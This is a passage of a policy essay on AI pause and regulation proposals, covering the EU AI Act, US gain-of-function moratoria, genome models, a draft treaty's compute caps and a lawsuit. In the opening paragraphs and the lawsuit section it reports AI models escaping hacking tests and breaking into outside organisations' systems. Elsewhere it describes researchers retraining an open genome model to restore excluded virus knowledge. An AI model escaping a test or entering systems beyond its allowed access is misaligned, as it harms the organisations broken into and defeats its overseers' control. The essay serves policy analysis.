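Critics of this approach reply that it comes too late, because a capable model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before anybody puts it to a bad use. Models from three developers have entered outside organisations' systems without being asked to do anything that Article 5 bans. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model got into three outside organisations that summer. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

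Whether the chapter on general-purpose models covers such tests is disputed. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the chapter's duties apply to an advanced model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, a developer must manage a model's risks long before selling it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the exclusion for research and development exempts testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market, and that lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

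The hardest case is a model that its developer never sells. OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act, and that the question is especially important when companies use AI in-house to develop more AI. The guidelines give this argument some support, because they treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A research model used for neither purpose would be much harder to bring under the Act.

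Reporting has the same weakness. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident, but Soares notes that the company had failed to file a report the Act required after an earlier escape in May.

Euronews reported that the AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks staff, expertise and political backing. He wants clearer rules and deterrent fines, but opposes a ban on research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin is less sure that withdrawing a model achieves much, since a company can say it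 has shut the model down and moved on to another.

The critics are right that a ban on uses could not have prevented these incidents. Their objection is weaker against supervision, because legislators could tie the duties to training or internal use instead of sale. But supervision would then have to work before the damage was done, and so far officials in Brussels have asked their questions after the break-ins. Regulators could act earlier without stopping training by restricting a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems, which is one of Pandit's suggestions.

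## Biology: moratoria on specialised research and limits on specialised AI

The European Union supervises general-purpose AI models without halting them. The United States has gone further in biology, twice cutting off federal funding for a narrow class of experiments because of what they might produce. That class was far more specific than "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", but officials still struggled to say which experiments it covered.

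Most gain-of-function research is harmless. The dispute is about the experiments within it that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Virologists do them to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

### The funding pause of 2014

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the dispute to two papers that a US advisory board reviewed in late 2011. Their authors had made a deadly bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which virologists often use as a model for humans. In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues voluntarily agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

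The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with a deadly one. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they weakened the assumption that the best laboratories could safely hold one.

The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) According to an official FAQ from the U.S. Government (2014), the pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, but not computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or most testing of natural strains. Research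 under existing contracts had to stop, while scientists with existing grants were only asked to stop. Privately funded work could continue.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the moratorium might affect. Its director, Francis Collins, told reporters that the final figure was 21 and that ten of those projects later received money through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (December 2017). Those ten therefore restarted while the moratorium was still in force. The rules allowed exemptions only for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

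This halt would end when the government adopted a policy for funding such research, an unusually easy condition to meet. Officials expected that to take less than a year, but it took three years and two months, including two international symposia and a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. PauseAI's condition, that somebody learns to build provably safe AI, requires a scientific discovery rather than just a new policy.

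The new policy replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects, in which officials above the funding agency would check each project against eight criteria. Two of these required that the enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that researchers might always meet the requirement about safer methods. If they ask whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can give a certain answer.

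According to Epstein, reviewers examined only four projects in about seven years. After changes to the plans, they approved two projects that the pause had frozen. A third received funding only for its less risky parts, and they rejected the fourth in 2024.

### A narrow target with a blurred edge

Four is suspiciously low, because in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institution did research that might create enhanced pathogens of the kind the policy covered. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

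Some researchers objected to the words "reasonably anticipated", since nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. The same reply supports halting AI training before anyone can test the finished model. But forecasting is harder for AI, because the developer of a larger general model cannot list in advance what it will learn to do. A virologist proposes a particular change to a particular virus, and reviewers can compare the proposal with earlier work.

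The most public dispute was over coronavirus research that the NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The agency decided that neither the pause nor the later reviews applied, but it required the scientists to stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein points out that Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that met the policy's criteria for review.

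Officials had also changed how they defined the research covered. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, which made it fairly simple to apply but left out every other pathogen. The 2017 rules covered any pathogen that an experiment was likely to make both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whatever the starting organism. That definition should last longer because it applies to pathogens nobody has thought of yet, but applying it takes more judgement. AI regulators face a similar choice between compute thresholds and capability thresholds.

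### The return of the moratorium

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH (2025) stopped funding such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended others. Its infectious disease staff had listed projects that might be covered, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency called these removals inappropriate and said its leadership had ordered staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

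The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, put the total at more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. Another 172 were flagged for possible suspension. The 2014 pause had not covered tuberculosis.

A permanent rule followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might fall into this class to confirm that it does not. Researchers must certify their proposals, and they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they break the rules. The 2025 suspensions continue until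 agencies set up the reviews and issue their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

The society of American microbiologists told CIDRAP that the policy's broad definitions would hamper the country's response to infectious disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, also criticised the policy, saying that the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (in a report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

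This history partly supports Matthew Barnett's fear that temporary moratoria become permanent. The 2014 pause ended, but the ban returned in a wider form after a pandemic whose origin is still disputed. Although the rule covered a narrow subject, it widened because each attempt to close a gap in the definition brought in more research.

### Models trained on biological sequences

The 2014 pause and the 2026 policy both exempt work done purely on computers. Under the 2026 policy, scientists may use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that, for computational work, the White House will instead set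 up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about the largest training runs, including their security measures and the results of safety tests, but it did not forbid any training. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA.

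The lower figure makes sense because a general model spends most of its training on ordinary text and code, while a biological model spends nearly all of it on the subject that causes concern. A biological model can therefore become very good at biology on a small budget. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released in February 2025, is a good illustration. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The approximation used earlier for language models gives:

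*C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.*

Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold in Biden's order but only a forty-fifth of the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the general threshold alone would not have covered it. The biological threshold no longer applied either, because Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2's release.

The threshold also did not cover general models trained on a great deal of biology along with everything else. Such a model would not count as trained "primarily" on sequences, so its developer would have had to report it only above 10²⁶ operations. Compute also does not indicate which sequences a model has learned from, so the same reporting rule would have applied to a model of plant genes and a model of human viruses trained with the same amount of compute.

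Evo 2's developers tried to limit the risk by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report that the model then did poorly on those viruses in their tests, as intended. However, they published the weights, so anyone could train the model further.

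Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested the safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* by training the model further on viruses of the excluded kind. The model then made better predictions about related viruses it had not seen. The recovery was partial, and on one harder task the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested only predictions on a computer and did not make a virus. Still, leaving out data protects an open model only until somebody adds the data back. A developer who kept the weights private could refuse to let customers train the model on that data.

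Few binding rules now apply to specialised biological models. A model that outputs only DNA sequences does not meet the European Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks their developers must address. Evo 2 is too small and too specialised to be covered. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts writing about US pathogen policy in 2024 had asked the government for rules on computational tools, including AI. In its 2026 policy, the government promised only to monitor such tools.

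### Can a chatbot turn a novice into a virologist?

Biological models are mostly useful to people who already know what to ask for and can test the result in a laboratory. The usual fear about general models is that they will let many more people do such work, by explaining procedures to novices and finding their mistakes. The best public evidence on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

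The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

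On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis designed after the results were in, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

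So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it is weak evidence that they had no effect.

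Other features of the trial may also have hidden an effect. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. However, the work was easier than it would be in reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

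Most sessions used models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only in the last weeks. These models are now more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, models with high scores on biology tests gave beginners little practical help, but it doesn't show whether pausing today's general models would prevent biological harm.

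### When a general model runs the specialised one

A biological model may extend what experts can do, and a general model may let more people do it. The two kinds of model are increasingly used together, which makes it harder for a pause to address these dangers separately. A general model acting as an agent (a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal) can choose a specialised tool, run it and interpret the output.

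Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such an arrangement in *The Virtual Lab*. A team of agents, all running on a general language model, designed small antibodies against newer variants of the Covid virus. The agents chose several specialised protein programs, including a relative of AlphaFold 3, and combined them into a design process, with occasional guidance from a human researcher. They produced 92 designs, two of which looked promising in laboratory tests. The researchers were experts doing useful medical work, so the study does not prove that a novice could have done the same. But the agents did most of the choosing and operating of the software, which once took a specialist.

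A moratorium on biological models alone would address the main danger if that danger were an expert designing something new. Relatively few organisations train such models, so few would have to stop, but the benefits lost would include vaccines and treatments. The moratorium would not cover a general model that helps a beginner follow known procedures. It also would not remove the biological models that people have already downloaded, which later general agents might operate better than today's can.

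Stopping only the general models has the opposite weakness. It could slow the spread of expertise and keep more capable agents from reaching the tools, but experts could still build and use specialised models themselves, as researchers did when they repurposed MegaSyn without a chatbot. Some specialised models are worrying because of their specialty, which makes biology a hard case for anyone who sees specialised AI as the safer path.

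Halting development of both specialised and general-purpose AI would fit the harm better, but it would be much more disruptive and would still leave existing models in use. Lawmakers could instead regulate the step where a design becomes a physical thing. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists and other technology executives in asking US lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, as Nextgov reported. Such screening works the same way whether the customer used a genome model, a chatbot or neither, and it would interrupt far less research than a moratorium on either kind of AI.

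Biological risk is a weaker reason to pause general AI when suppliers screen orders. Screening does not reduce the other harms that general models might cause, such as hacking or escaping human control, because no supplier stands between the model's output and the damage.

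## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Calls to ban superintelligence stem mainly from the fear that a general AI system might escape human control. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's successor to its 2023 letter, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a ban rather than the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

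The statement opposes superintelligence but gives no way to measure how close a model is to it, so an official inspecting a data centre could not use it to decide whether to stop a particular training run. The lack of a measure may have helped the statement attract signatures, since people can oppose superintelligence without agreeing on which of today's projects lead to it.

A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a detailed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium.

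### The limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the rules instead limit the number of operations used in training. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the coalition presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. The halt is justified by what future general systems might do, and this presumption lets the coalition enforce it using a number that inspectors can check now.

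| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of approval and monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with prior approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Illegal |

The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling. The draft forbids new training but would let people keep using all of these models.

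In the monitored band, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give officials access to the data and estimate the compute before starting. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run. Inspectors would also notice if a developer trained a hundred specialised models to link together, the loophole that a reader of Nora Belrose's essay described.

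### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored band but would struggle to reach the ceiling.

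A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours, so inspectors would also have to monitor how the chips are used. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work. They could require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

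The timetable is optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

### Why the limit is below today's frontier

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If some unknown level of ability would let a system permanently disempower humanity, a developer could pass that level without warning. They conclude that training should be limited to a scale at which experience suggests models are harmless, with a margin to allow for better methods.

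The draft treaty is also meant to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments would have to control how people run the model as well as how they train its successors. In Bostrom's calculations, pausing later is better, but only if the developer can keep the dangerous system secure.

Unpredictability would justify a ceiling of 10²³ just as well as one of 10²⁴. The draft's figure comes from experience with models up to 2025, and developers have since gained experience with much larger ones, so someone could argue for raising the ceiling whenever a bigger model turns out to be harmless. That policy would work until the first harmful model, and the case for an early limit depends on the belief that humanity could not recover from that model. For recoverable harms, such as most hacking, uncertainty is a reason to test carefully and expand slowly, but a much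 weaker reason to stop.

The ceiling also fits its purpose loosely, because it limits training operations regardless of what a model learns. Evo 2, the genome model in the previous section, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a successor of the same size would be illegal unless its developers obtained an exemption. The technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto them. The draft distinguishes specialised from general AI mainly through these exemptions.

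### How a fixed ceiling erodes

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *g* each year. After *t* years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations can do what would have taken

*10²⁴ × gᵗ operations*

with the methods available when the treaty began. The ceiling would then permit the ability of an original 10²⁶ run once *gᵗ* = 100, which takes log 100 / log *g* years.

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, from a 2024 study. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a newer estimate of about 6. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60.

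| Yearly gain (*g*) | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after three years | Years until it matches an original 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 |

The lower limits weaken at the same rate. With a threefold yearly gain, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match the ability of today's forbidden 10²⁴ run in about four years. To stay equally strict, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and inspectors would soon be looking for individual computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with the threefold gain, this would cut the cost of a given ability nearly fourfold a year.

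These rates may be too high for a world in which governments capped the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement came from growth in compute, because some methods help only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Under a cap, developers would lose much of the benefit of such techniques.

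In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress at a fixed, very small scale. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, combining the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and would take about seven years to erode the treaty's ceiling by a factor of 100. This is only a rough guide, because they used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute the ceiling allows, and their tests were fairly easy.

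The pace is also hard to forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much more ability a fixed training budget yields each year, and its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The speedup reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so it is not an estimate of *g*, but it makes a slow decline look less likely.

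Nobody could therefore write a reliable schedule of reductions into the treaty. The draft makes the technical body's director responsible for lowering the limits. In an emergency, the director could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

### What a training limit misses

Developers also improve models after the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that this work adds a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with a threefold gain in the main run, that makes *g* = 9, and the ceiling would erode by a factor of 100 in about two years.

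The draft would limit further training of a model to 10²³ operations. People have already downloaded many powerful models, so governments could not stop their use, but they could prevent large modifications. Small modifications would remain legal, including typical fine-tuning of a model trained on 10²⁵ operations.

The draft does not cap the compute that people use to run models, although using more of it also makes models more capable. Its definition of training methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which do not change the model. Running a model also gets cheaper over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about 3.2-fold a year. If that continued, the same chips could do about three times as much work each year as the year before, without new training.

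Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now harder to defend. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

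Even the lower estimates matter, because Scher and colleagues had warned that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on running models, which would be more invasive than controls on training them. Inspectors would have to know what the models in a data centre were working on, whereas under the draft they mostly need to know whether the chips are training anything.

### The ban on research

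The draft tries to stop AI methods from improving, because better methods would undermine its ceiling on compute. Scher and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Ordinary progress would steadily erode the limit. A single invention could do so suddenly; the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Researchers might also find a different route to general AI that needs few chips.

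The draft restricts work on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper. It also restricts training methods designed to avoid monitored facilities, as well as research into better AI chips and how to make them. Officials would place each topic in a monitored or a forbidden category, and nobody could fund, teach or publish work in the forbidden one. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, although some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

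The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. That condition is hard to apply in advance. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on the specialised task of machine translation, and a reviewer would probably have classed their project as harmless. The transformer later became the basis for general-purpose language models. A reviewer who foresaw this would have had to block research that also improved translation.

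The draft would burden specialised work in other ways. A hospital group training a diagnostic model on 10²³ operations could use only approved methods and would have to give inspectors access to patient data, unless it had an exemption. More efficient chips would make medical models cheaper to run too. If Patel and Han are right that most gains come from better data, restricting algorithms alone would not be enough. The draft's definition of training methods also covers selecting and generating data, so cleaning up collections of text could count as controlled research.

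The ban makes the compute ceiling more durable, but what it prohibits is much harder to define. Two inspectors who can agree on whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations could easily disagree about whether a paper "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance".

### When the halt would end

The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. They do not fix the conditions for lifting it, but suggest several: a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

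The parties would review the treaty every three years, but every member of its executive council would have to agree to any amendment. The initial members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the halt going alone. The requirement is meant to stop short-term pressure from weakening the rules, but it also makes Matthew Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends more plausible. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments can shorten a long halt if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

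### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and surrendering America's lead. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. This comparison is persuasive to anyone who gives great weight to future generations, but less so to someone who counts only people now alive. In Bostrom's simplest model, building superintelligence can be worthwhile for people now alive at risks far above 10%, although in his fuller version it is often better to wait a few years first.

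A country could join the treaty and cheat. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. By their figures, 100,000 of these chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. They expect satellite images, electricity records, informers and spies to expose any large project, and they would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

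Hiding a big data centre would be difficult, but a surprise inspection of an undeclared site needs the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would have to rely on its intelligence services, then decide whether to attack a nuclear power over what they had found. The treaty therefore looks easier to enforce against small countries than against the two whose compliance matters most. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign it, and propose starting with shared information and smaller agreements.

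**Freedom of research.** Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but say that the halt would fail without them. They cite US nuclear weapons law, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also respond to the worry that monitoring researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments, arguing that superintelligence could give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people.

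The erosion calculation supports the paper's claim that limits on research are needed if the halt lasts decades. A halt of two or three years could rely mainly on a compute ceiling set low enough at the start to allow for research gains over that period. Critics who reject limits on research therefore have reason to prefer a short halt, and supporters of a long halt have to defend those limits.

### Asking a court for a halt

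In November 2026 four American non-profits took a route that needs no treaty and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the court to stop the companies under a Californian law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs rely partly on past harm, including the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. They also quote the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence at all.

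EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the nonprofits' proposed court order, which would bar each of the five companies from developing or deploying a system more capable than its own best system on the day of filing. This has the same defect as "more powerful than GPT-4", since capability is not a single quantity. It would also set a different limit for each company, so a company that was behind in November would have to stay behind. Developers outside the lawsuit, including every Chinese one, could continue building more capable systems.

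The plaintiffs also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. That request covers the use of existing models, which the draft treaty barely restricted, so it would apply even if nobody started another large training run.

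## Forbidding the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

The nonprofits in San Francisco want to stop AI systems from running AI research by themselves, however much compute the systems use. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a broader rule that also depends on how a system works. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay some months before the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. He argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could build systems with one or two of these properties, under stricter rules if they had two. Systems with all three would be prohibited until their developers could guarantee that they were safe enough.

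### The three properties

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Strong generality means the system has a wide scope, performs tasks its developers never deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

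| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives |
| Leading general AI agent of late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The first three rows follow Aguirre's examples, although he does not rate a self-driving car's intelligence. The fourth row applies his definitions to newer systems, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

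These cases are fairly clear, but others are not. Aguirre counts image generators as narrow, whereas the European Commission treats large ones as probably general-purpose. He also counts MuZero, a program that learns to play many different games, as strongly general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate generality from 0 to 5. They put AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at 1, a Waymo self-driving car at 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 at 3, and they give mastery of board games as an example of level 2. A cut-off at 3 would therefore probably exclude MuZero, while a cut-off at 2 would include the car. Misjudging generality matters less under Aguirre's plan than under a ban on generality alone, because misjudging one property usually moves a system by only one tier.

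### What the tiers forbid

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus an off switch nobody can remove |
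| Above 10²⁷ training operations, or 10²⁰ operations a second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Only the last row is an outright ban, which would last until countries agreed to lift it. The fourth row is a conditional halt that puts the burden of proof on the developer, who could train a system with all three properties if its plan were approved. If Aguirre is right that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an AI system reliably care about what people want, this halt would work much like a ban for now.

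The training cap is a thousand times higher than the ceiling in the draft treaty, and no model had reached it when Aguirre wrote. The second cap covers something the treaty left open, the compute that people use to run a model. By Aguirre's estimate, OpenAI's o3 spent up to 10²² operations on a puzzle that a competent person might solve in 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, it would need

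*10²² operations ÷ 100 seconds = 10²⁰ operations a second,*

which is exactly the cap, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. A system that reasoned as laboriously as o3 could therefore think about as fast as a human but no faster. If better methods cut the work per puzzle to a tenth, the same cap would allow ten times human speed, so this limit would erode like the treaty's.

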